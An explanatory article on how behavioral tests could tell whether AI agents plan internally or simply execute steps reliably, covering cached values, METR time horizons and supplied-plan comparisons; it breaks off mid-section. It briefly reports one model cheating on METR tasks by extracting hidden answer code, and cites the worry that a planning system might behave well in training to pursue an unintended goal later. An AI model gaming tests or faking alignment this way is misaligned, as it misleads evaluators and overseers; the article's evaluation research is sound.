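# Behavioral tests for telling internal planning from reliable stepwise execution in AI agents

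## The two explanations and what a test has to rule out

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It might open a file, run a command, look at the output and then act again. When an agent finishes a long task, two different processes could explain its success. In internal planning, the agent compares possible future courses of action and uses the comparison to choose what to do now. In stepwise execution, the agent chooses each action from the present situation alone, without working out where it leads, and finishes the task because it makes very few mistakes. Behavioral tests are meant to distinguish the two by what the agent does, without inspecting the network inside it.

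An agent that plans and an agent that reliably executes one step at a time can deliver the same working system, and the logs of their actions may match line for line. Suppose a company wants to move forty services from an old database to a new one while its website stays up. It should first build a compatibility layer that lets both databases run side by side. A team that skips the layer makes faster progress for two days, then finds that it cannot move the billing service without breaking thirty others. The planning agent works out what would happen if it moved billing first, predicts the breakage, and builds the layer before touching any other code. The stepwise agent never considers billing. It writes the layer because its training included thousands of migrations, and doing so scored well in repositories that looked like this one. It then gets each of the next 400 edits right.

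An agent without foresight can finish a long task if it rarely makes a fatal error. If each of 400 steps carries an independent 0.2% chance of a fatal error, the agent finishes about 45% of the time. At 0.02% per step, it finishes about 92% of the time. Agents can therefore complete much longer tasks than they used to without having become better at planning.

The distinction matters in AI safety largely because of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which called a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training might produce such a network or one that only applies learned rules. The two can behave alike during training and differently later. In an unfamiliar setting, learned rules tend to fail, while a network that searches may remain competent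 but pursue an objective its designers never intended. If it also understands that it is in training, it may work out that behaving well now will serve that objective later. An agent that plans need not have a bad objective, but the worry is about the internal process, which a good score on a task does not reveal.

### Terms

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines the "agent" as whatever picks the next action, which is the language model together with its prompting and decoding. The surrounding software (the control loop, tools, memory and retry logic) is the harness, or scaffold. If a scaffold searches over possible plans and gives the model one subtask at a time, the system is planning even though the agent isn't. Chen and colleagues consider how much long-task ability comes from the model, and how much from the harness, one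 of the field's main open measurement problems.

A policy is a rule that takes the history of what an agent has observed and gives a probability for each action it could take next. Every agent has one, whether or not it plans, so having a policy doesn't imply any particular way of arriving at those probabilities. Lookahead means working out what would follow from an action before taking it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, call behavior model-based when it relies on lookahead with a model, by which they mean a predictor of what situation an action leads to. Model-free behavior uses no such predictor when choosing an action. A language model can behave in either way, even though its name includes the word "model".

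A language model can look ahead in its written reasoning or in its activations. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text the model produces before it answers or acts. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network's layers as it produces each piece of text.

Task length also differs from planning depth. Task length is the number of steps a task takes, or the time a skilled human would need to do it. Planning depth is how many steps ahead a consequence can be and still affect the current choice. Retyping ten thousand paper records is a very long task with a planning depth of about one. A chess problem with a forced mate in four takes only four moves to solve but requires a planning depth of seven, counting both players' moves.

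Some researchers prefer to define planning by its effects. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They choose to measure planning by an agent's behavior, including how well it generalizes, how little data it needs, and whether extra time to think helps it. That is reasonable if the goal is to build agents that perform well, but the safety argument needs the stricter definition because it depends on whether the agent is searching internally.

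### Four explanations of one success

If the migration agent builds the compatibility layer first, one possible explanation is lookahead in the activations. The network represents the state the codebase would be in after each possible first step, and those representations determine which step it outputs, without any of this appearing in the text. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a rough idea of how much models can do this way. Using 43 benchmarks, it estimates that models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, without written reasoning and with 50% reliability. That is enough for some lookahead, but probably not for planning a whole migration. However, an agent that takes 400 actions could look a short way ahead before each one.

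The lookahead may instead happen in the written reasoning. The agent writes that moving billing first would break the services that share its tables, considers the alternative, and picks it. This is the easiest explanation to believe, because anyone can read the text. But it counts as internal planning only if the written comparison determines the action, and a model could write a sound comparison after its activations had already fixed the choice.

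A third explanation is that the agent chooses actions using cached values instead of working out the consequences afresh. Cached values are learned estimates of how good an action is. The agent would then build the layer because it has learned a high value for doing so in similar situations.

Last, the plan may have come from outside the agent. The prompt may list the steps, the repository may contain a migration guide, or the scaffold may issue the subtasks in order. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives an example of this. A man named Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, by relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The lookahead in his play is real, but it all comes from the grandmasters.

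Real agents may combine planning and stepwise execution. Chess programs commonly look a few moves ahead, then use cached, learned values to score the positions they reach. An agent might likewise follow a supplied plan and look ahead only when a step fails. For many agents, then, asking how far ahead they look, and at which points, is more useful than asking whether they plan.

### Cached values can produce perfect long-run choices

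An agent that acts greedily on correct cached values behaves optimally over any stretch of time without looking ahead, because those values already account for future rewards. This is the main obstacle to inferring planning from behavior.

Write Q(s, a) for the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible ever after. The correct values satisfy

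Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards, and E is the average over whatever chance is involved. Now let the agent take, in every situation, the action with the largest Q. Could any other way of acting do better? It would have to begin with some action a, and by definition it could then earn at most Q(s, a), which is no larger than the number the greedy agent already picked. The same reasoning applies in the next situation and in every one after it. The distance to the payoff appears nowhere in the argument.

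In the migration, suppose that moving billing first earns 2 points of visible progress but leads to a mess whose best continuation is worth −5. Without discounting, the value of that move is −3. Building the layer first loses 1 point but leads to a state worth 10, so its value is 9. The caching agent builds the layer because 9 is the larger of the two stored values. To an observer, this looks like patience and foresight, because the agent gives up an immediate gain for a payoff hundreds of steps away.

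Training worked out the consequences in small pieces. After each practice step, a typical learning rule moves the stored value of the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the highest stored value for any action in the next situation. Over many runs, the value of a late reward spreads back one step at a time to the opening move. A language model need not contain a table of these values, because training that rewards successful outcomes can have the same effect by changing its action probabilities directly.

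A myopic trap is an action that looks best at the present step but leads to a worse final result. Only agents that chase immediate reward will take it. An agent with good cached values will avoid it without planning.

Cached values can become wrong when the rewards or routes differ from those in training. If the new database supports side-by-side running by itself, the layer is wasted effort. An agent with lookahead can see this as soon as it learns about the feature, but stored values that don't reflect it stay at 9 and −3 until new practice corrects them. This difference is harder to interpret in language models, because their cached values can depend on the whole prompt. If training included migrations in which the prompt mentioned such a feature, the right response to it may also be cached.

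### The lookup-table argument

Block described an extreme, general case of this difficulty. In his thought experiment, a very large team lists every string of sentences that people could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The number of such strings is enormous but finite, and a machine stores them all. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the team did all the thinking when it wrote the list.

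The argument also applies to planning, with little change. A table that paired every possible history of a migration with the right next command would pass any test of fixed length without looking ahead. So no finite set of behaviors logically determines the mechanism that produced it.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block does the arithmetic himself: with 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences to the hour, the list has 10^1500 entries, more than there are particles in the universe. His answer is that his argument requires only a logically possible machine, because his target is a definition, the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly. (*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes even this and puts the machine's fault in its linguistic behavior rather than in its processes.)

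A tester wants to know which process produced the behavior of an actual system, one of limited size and with a known kind of training, so it matters whether that system could feasibly use a given process. Block reasons the same way about people. He says the experimental evidence from cognitive psychology, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea that humans are string-searchers. On this view, behavior can't define planning, but it can still favor planning over a named rival in situations too new and too numerous for the rival to have stored responses to them.

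It is easy to generate more situations than a network can store individually. Twelve software modules in a fixed order form 66 pairs, and in each pair the later module either depends on the earlier one or doesn't. That gives 2^66 possible patterns of dependency, about 7 × 10^19. Even a network with trillions of weights cannot hold an entry for each.

That rules out a literal table but not cached values, because learned values generalize. Results from Guez and colleagues are a reason for caution here. They trained networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The levels had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, and a program generated too many of them for a network to memorize. After a billion training steps, their recurrent network, which had no built-in planning procedure, solved 99% of the test levels. A plain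 convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, solved 92%. Networks whose architecture imitates a planning algorithm did worse: 84% for one that rolls out imagined futures (its developers had reported 90% under somewhat different training), 57% for one shaped like a search tree, and 56% for one modeled on a classical method for computing values.

The plain network's 92% could come from some form of search learned in its layers, or from learned values that transfer well from one level to the next. A test of planning therefore needs not only novelty and large numbers, but also situations in which well-generalized cached values and lookahead would lead to different actions.

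### How much a result counts

A result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely if the first is true than if the second is. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying a person's prior odds by it gives their updated odds.

Suppose a tester writes migration tasks with a twist that makes the usual first move wrong. An agent with lookahead finds the new right move in 80% of these tasks, and an agent that acts on cached values finds it in 20%. If the agent under test finds it in one task, the odds in favor of lookahead are multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so someone who had considered the two explanations equally likely should now give lookahead a probability of 80%. On ordinary migrations, suppose the success rates are 95% and 90%. A success there multiplies the odds by about 1.06 and moves the same person from 50% to a little over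 51%. Even ten fully independent ordinary successes would multiply the odds by only about 1.7, which is less than one success on a task with the twist.

The tasks usually won't be independent either. If all ten come from one template, an agent with a single habit that happens to suit the template will pass all ten, so the ten passes provide about as much evidence as one. A likelihood ratio of four favoring lookahead over cached values also doesn't necessarily favor lookahead over other explanations. If the scaffold reads the twist and revises the subtasks, an agent following the supplied plan is just as likely to succeed as one that looks ahead, so the result can't distinguish between them. Researchers who publish a claim that an agent plans should specify which alternative explanation their evidence counts against.

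The 80% and the 20% are the weak point in such a calculation, because a tester who guesses them can get nearly any answer, and one who guesses them after seeing the result will tend to get the answer they hoped for. The tester can instead measure them with known-type controls, which are agents built to plan, or built not to, that go through the same test under the same conditions. A planner control might be a search program with an accurate simulator of the task. A caching control might be an agent that learned its values on ordinary migrations and is then tested with those values frozen and no simulator.

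Controls also expose broken tests. If the planner control fails, the test is measuring something besides planning, maybe skill with an awkward interface. If the caching control succeeds, the tasks contain a shortcut. And if both score about the same, no result from the agent under test can show whether it plans.

The Sokoban figures show why testers must classify a control by what its program does. A network whose architecture was designed for planning may learn to use that structure for something else, and a tester who labeled such a network "the planner" would have taken 56% as typical of planning. It also helps if the controls resemble the agent under test. Rates measured on a small search program may not transfer to a language model that sometimes misreads instructions. A better pair might use the same language model twice, once as the front end of a search program and once after training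 it to act immediately on learned values.

Few evaluations are set up like this. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, observe that current methods mostly look at how well an agent performs and neglect how it does so. They call for environments built to isolate behavioral differences, and for methods that recover an agent's decision strategy from its sequence of actions.

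### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

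METR's estimates of the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The confidence interval for the last estimate is 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, when only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

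METR's June estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how the model's cheating is scored. According to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026), the model extracted hidden source code in one task that detailed the expected answer. A model can finish a long task this way without planning the work or carrying it out.

METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its headline figures have circulated mostly second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse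 on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These lengths depend heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore closer to hours than to a week. For 80% reliability, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates a length of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment in the agents' favor, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Difficulty also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026),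 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

None of these figures measures planning depth. METR says a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because its tasks must be coherent units that cannot be trivially split up. Its example of a proper long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent could do much of that with little lookahead, by responding well to the latest error with a record of earlier attempts in view. A long horizon is about equally likely whether an agent looks ahead, has excellent cached values, or has a scaffold that keeps it on track, so it does little to distinguish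 these explanations.

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. An agent can fail at stringing actions together because it does not know which step should come next, or because it knows but makes a mistake along the way. An agent that already has the correct list of steps can fail only in the second way.

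## Measuring execution alone by supplying the plan

The migration agent might break the billing service on its third day because it put the steps in the wrong order or because it mistyped a table name in step 212. A tester who counts both failures as bad planning will underrate agents that plan well but make mistakes in execution. In the supplied-plan condition, the tester gives the agent the correct steps in order, so that it can't fail by ordering them wrongly, and measures how well it carries them out.

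Execution with a supplied plan is worth measuring first because it sets a rough ceiling on performance. An agent that completes 60% of migrations when given the correct plan will rarely do better when it has to find the plan itself. If it completes 55% without the plan, bad planning can explain very little of its failure.

### How small error rates become long tasks

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes H steps with probability p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms. This gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), so

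H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is about 693. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the two lengths to about 22 and 223.

An increase in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to show that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in step accuracy shrink. The formula has no term for planning, so the horizon could grow even tenfold without any more lookahead.

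The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, so it can handle tasks ten times as long, again without any foresight. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, which is harder to adjust for. One option is to use survival models, which let the failure rate change over a task.

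### A task with nothing left to plan

To see how far real models are from constant accuracy, Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the tester names one or more words, and the model adds their values to a running total. If the words in the first turn are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If the words in the second turn are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39. The sequence of words is the plan, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs.

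The first experiment used one word per turn and no written reasoning. It tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant step accuracy would have to be as low as 95.5% to produce that result.

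Larger models sustained longer runs, even though extra knowledge or a better search for plans would not have helped with the task. Someone who saw only the longer runs might well have credited the larger models with better planning.

Step accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates its last stated total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so earlier errors alone don't explain the drop. Over many turns, the models were nearly perfect at only looking up words and at only adding pairs of numbers. They slowly got worse at keeping a running total of numbers given to them directly, and did worst when they also had to look up the numbers. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of a changing state while doing something else.

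Writing the state down may help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which tested the same Qwen3 models, reports that a counter the models wrote out did not slip. For comparison, it cites an experiment with 196 dependent tool calls in which an unwritten count of the rounds slipped.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline could come from the growing length of the model's context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an invented history containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

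When the invented history contained no errors, any remaining decline in accuracy had to come from length. The smaller models declined, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect. But planting more errors lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the way that best fits what came before, which makes another wrong answer more likely after a series of them.

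Thinking removed the self-conditioning effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, these models write out reasoning before each answer, as reinforcement learning trained them to do, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning alone was not enough, since planted errors still lowered the accuracy of Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step because the prompt told them to. The training may have made the Qwen3 models favor correct answers over answers consistent with earlier ones. It may also matter that the software deletes earlier thinking from the history, so the model works out each turn afresh. Cutting old turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in a model without thinking mode, which gives the second explanation some support.

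The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory task. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks are correct is subjective.

Thinking also lets a model carry out far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tried got past six words. With thinking, the longest lists were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. At a constant error rate, that would be about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. The task required no planning, so these gains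 are all in execution. If an agent does better on long tasks when it thinks, a tester therefore can't assume that it used the thinking to look ahead.

Those models are from 2025. *Think Fast* (2026), the source of the three-minute estimate for answers without written reasoning, tests newer models on a related task. It finds that, under the same condition, even the best of them reliably follow a chain of data through only five or six links.

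*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on complete tasks, calls long-horizon execution a central bottleneck even for the top models, including GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32 of the benchmark's 77 tasks, and models in general made significant progress on tasks they then failed. But an agent with a bad plan can also make significant progress before it fails, so this pattern alone doesn't show that poor execution caused the failures.

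### Three versions of the same task

A tester can measure execution separately from planning by running each task in three versions. In the first, the agent gets only the goal. In the second, it also gets the correct plan. In the third, it gets a plan it wrote in an earlier run, before taking any action.

An agent has probability q of finding an adequate plan and probability e of carrying out such a plan. If the two are independent, it succeeds with probability q × e when the plan is withheld and e when the plan is supplied. Dividing the first success rate by the second gives q. The numbers below are invented.

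| Agent | Plan withheld | Correct plan supplied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| New version with better execution | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| New version with better planning | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

Both new versions improved from 0.40 to 0.48 on the ordinary task, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. In the middle row, the supplied-plan score also rose by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.96, so the ratio stays at 0.5 and the whole gain is in execution. The scores should be divided rather than subtracted, because the gap between the two conditions widened from 0.40 to 0.48 in that row, and a tester who looked at the gap would wrongly conclude that planning had become worse.

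Estimating the ratio precisely takes many runs. With 100 independent runs in each condition, a measured ratio of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.65, which is too wide to distinguish the last two rows. With 1,000 runs in each, the interval narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54.

The third version separates the benefit of a good plan from the benefit of having any plan. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time with no plan, 55% with its own and 80% with the correct one. The first 15 points come from having written steps, which may help the agent keep track of where it is, and the other 25 come from having better steps. The tester also has to check that the agent followed the plan, since *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that only 22–45% of runs under a generic setup kept the structure of the declared plan.

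An agent can reach a ratio near 1 without internal planning, because good cached values or a migration guide remembered from training can also lead it to the right order. A low ratio with a high supplied-plan score is more informative. It means the agent can perform every step but often fails to find the right steps in the right order unaided, which is evidence that neither lookahead nor cached values work well for it on these tasks.

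*Alpha* (2026) comes close to this comparison in robotics. It ran 75 matched pairs of manipulation tasks, using a scripted planner in one run of each pair and a language model in the other. The script succeeded in 64% of its runs and the language model in 44%, a ratio of 0.69. But in 15 of the pairs the experimenters had corrupted the planner's output, and there the script always succeeded and the language model never did. In the other 60 pairs, both succeeded on the same 33 tasks and failed on the same 27, so the ratio was 1. The whole gap therefore came from the pairs with planted faults, although the overall ratio makes it look like a weakness in planning. Something other than the plan must have limited both planners on the 27 tasks they failed.

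In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave plans to agents carrying out tasks on live websites. They built the plans from the essential intermediate goals that experts had marked for 104 tasks, then corrected the plans by hand. They conclude that low-level execution is the main bottleneck. But the plans averaged only about three subgoals, and a subgoal such as filtering the results by price leaves the agent to work out which menus to open and in what order. What they count as execution therefore includes some planning, and a tester who wants to exclude it has to supply the plan down to single actions.

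### When the ratio misleads

A correct plan may not suit the agent. Aghzal and colleagues found that a language model's own plans in ordinary prose averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 3.0 for human plans, so a plan that is complete for a person may skip something the model needs. If an agent succeeds in 40% of tasks alone and 35% with an unsuitable plan, dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.14, which can't be a probability. Milder cases are harder to spot because they raise the ratio but leave it below 1. The tester can reduce the problem by taking plans from the agent's own successful runs or by offering several correct plans for each task.

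Agents also repair bad plans as they work. Suppose an agent starts with a sound plan in 30% of tasks and, in half of the others, runs into an error message that leads it to a better one. The ratio will be 0.65, even though the agent planned correctly in advance in only 30% of tasks. Recovery is valuable, but it is a response to the current situation and requires no lookahead. Scoring the agent's first few choices separately, before feedback can correct them, helps distinguish planning from recovery.

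Finally, the two kinds of failure may depend on each other. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of a good plan and a 90% chance of executing it. For the hard half, the chances are 10% and 50%. Averaged over all tasks, the agent finds a good plan half the time. But it succeeds in 43% of tasks without the plan and 70% with it, so the ratio is 0.61. The ratio overstates planning here because it gives more weight to the tasks the agent executes well, which are also the ones it plans well. If execution on the hard tasks improves to 90% and planning stays the same, the two success rates become 45% and 90%. The ratio then drops to 0.50, so the agent appears to have become worse at planning when it hasn't. Computing the ratio separately for easy and hard tasks avoids this mistake.

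Self-conditioning creates another dependence, because an agent that takes a wrong path fills its history with errors and may then make more mistakes on steps it would otherwise get right.

### Whole plans and single steps

Some researchers have the agent write the plan itself and vary how much of it must be written before acting. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of answering questions with search and database tools. In one, the agent writes out every tool call before making any, and revises the list only if a call fails. In the other, it chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. To find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, for example, the agent has to identify the parent company before it can look up that company's employee count.

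Across four models and five sets of questions, choosing one call at a time was not consistently more accurate than making a full plan, and full plans generally used far less text. GPT-5 mini scored 90.1% with full plans and 91.2% step by step on one set of database questions. Some differences were much larger. Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5% with full plans and 69.1% step by step on another database set, while Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with full plans and 61.5% step by step on questions about Wikipedia.

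If the step-by-step agents had been unable to look ahead, longer chains of dependent calls should have lowered their accuracy more than that of the agents with full plans. Longer chains lowered accuracy in both conditions, but in most settings Otani and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of the drop. This doesn't show that the step-by-step agents were looking ahead. They could have been, because the design limits only what a model outputs at each turn, and a model could work out several steps and output one. But either kind of agent could also have copied the order of the calls from the ten solved examples in its prompt, which were chosen for their similarity to the question.

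Some of what looked like bad planning was repetition. On the database questions where Gemini 3 Flash did much worse step by step, it repeated a call with identical inputs in 29.3% of cases, compared with 1.9% with full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan prompts a model to change its strategy. Self-conditioning on a history of failed calls could also explain the repetition, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

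*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores whole plans and next steps separately. To test whole plans, it has a model write a complete plan, including every tool call, before acting. To test next steps, it shows the model a partly finished run and has it predict the next one to three actions. A language model judges the answers. All twelve models tested did worse on whole plans. GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next steps right, while the older GPT-4o got 19.5% and 57.6%.

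Sun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that a complete strategy requires more than locally reasonable decisions. Compounding errors are a simpler explanation in some cases. Three independent decisions at 57.6% each would all be right 19.1% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's score for whole plans. The same calculation underestimates GPT-5's score, since even two independent decisions at 77.4% would give only 60%. GPT-5's errors may cluster in certain tasks, or the next-step cases may be harder than the average decision in a plan. The gap between the scores is therefore a poor measure of planning depth.

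A more useful part of the benchmark comes close to the test in which an agent gets back its own plan. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, which tests conversational agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash earned an average reward of 0.57 when it acted directly and 0.62 when it first wrote a plan and then followed it. In a third condition, a stronger model criticized the plan and the agent revised it before acting. The share of correct plans rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Either the agent had already been repairing many of its bad plans as it went, or it was failing for reasons that a better plan could not fix. Supplying a correct plan for every task would have helped to decide between these explanations, since a low score would then suggest that execution was the problem.

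### Predicting a whole task from its parts

The supplied-plan comparison assumes that an agent executes as well when it also has to plan as when it doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested something close to this assumption. They measured a model's skill at each part of a task separately, predicted how well it would do on the whole if it used those skills fully, and compared the prediction with what it did. Their score is

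goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

where each term is an average result and "random" is the result of acting at random. If random building gives an average of 10, the prediction is 15 and the model achieves 14, the score is 0.8. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

The tasks involve stacking blocks. In the simplest, a model takes noisy measurements of the blocks' heights and then has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Everitt and colleagues first recorded the errors each model made when it only had to measure. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times by adding such errors to the true heights, picking the two blocks that seemed tallest and recording the tower's true height. The average of these heights is the predicted height.

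A harder task, Plan and Execute, gives the model the heights of the blocks and asks it to build two towers as close to equal in height as possible. The model must think of arrangements, compare them, choose one and build it, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text. In a supplied-plan condition, Everitt and colleagues told the model which towers to build so that they could measure its building skill alone.

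Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to their predicted results on this task, but GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o did not. Both GPT models built requested towers almost perfectly, yet did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. Dividing their success without a supplied plan by their success with one would attribute the whole shortfall to planning, but the prediction had already accounted for how well these models generated, compared and selected arrangements.

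Models may put less effort into each part of a larger task. In the tasks with noisy measurements, every model took fewer measurements per block than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once and built a worse tower than it could have. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text didn't explain the drop.

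A model that failed to plan how the parts fit together would also fall short of its predicted performance. This seems to have been rare, judging by the logs, although the prompts for three of the four tasks had to include a reminder that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out thinking models because these often invented the environment's replies, so newer agents may behave differently. A tester can check by also scoring execution when the plan is withheld, recording whether the agent correctly carried out each step it decided on, even if that step was the wrong choice.

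## Building tasks in which an early choice pays off late

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still choose the wrong steps. To test whether it looks ahead when choosing, a tester can offer it a choice whose consequences appear much later. In a myopic trap, for example, the worse option looks better at first. But an agent with good cached values avoids familiar traps without looking ahead, so the tester also has to vary whether giving up the early gain is worthwhile.

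### Setting up the choice

Suppose an agent plays a courier who starts on the west bank of a river and has to make 40 stops. At the depot, it can either buy a bridge pass for 3 points or run a quick errand that earns 2. It doesn't have time for both, and only the depot sells passes. If the route later crosses the river, a courier without a pass pays a 10-point toll. Its instructions are to finish with as many points as possible.

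On a route that crosses the river, an agent loses 3 points if it buys the pass and 8 if it runs the errand (it gains 2, then loses 10). On a route that stays on the west bank, it still loses 3 points if it buys the pass, but gains 2 if it runs the errand. The right choice is 5 points better than the wrong one on either kind of route.

The pass costs something now and becomes useful d stops later, when the courier reaches the bridge. The errand gives the agent a reason not to buy it. The choice also has to be hard to reverse. If the agent could also buy a pass at the bridge, it could wait until it saw the bridge and buy one then, which takes no foresight.

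The tester then moves the bridge, say from stop 5 to stop 30, while keeping the route at 40 stops. If the route grew with the delay, the agent would have more chances to make mistakes, and its results would get worse for reasons unrelated to planning. The main score should be the choice at the depot rather than the final total, because the total also reflects execution errors, such as buying the right pass but then delivering a parcel to the wrong house.

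A long delay doesn't necessarily require much lookahead. If the prompt mentions that the route crosses the river at stop 30, the agent only has to read that sentence. The tester can prevent this by using a route sheet that lists the stops in random order, with each entry naming the next stop on the route. To learn whether the route crosses the river, the agent then has to start at the depot and follow the entries until it reaches the bridge, d links later. The value of d measures planning depth only if the agent has to trace the route this way.

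### Matched pairs

If every route the tester builds crosses the river, an agent with the habit of investing early will buy the pass every time without reading the sheet and get a perfect score. Language models could easily pick up this habit, since early investment tends to pay off in the games, stories and business advice they learn from.

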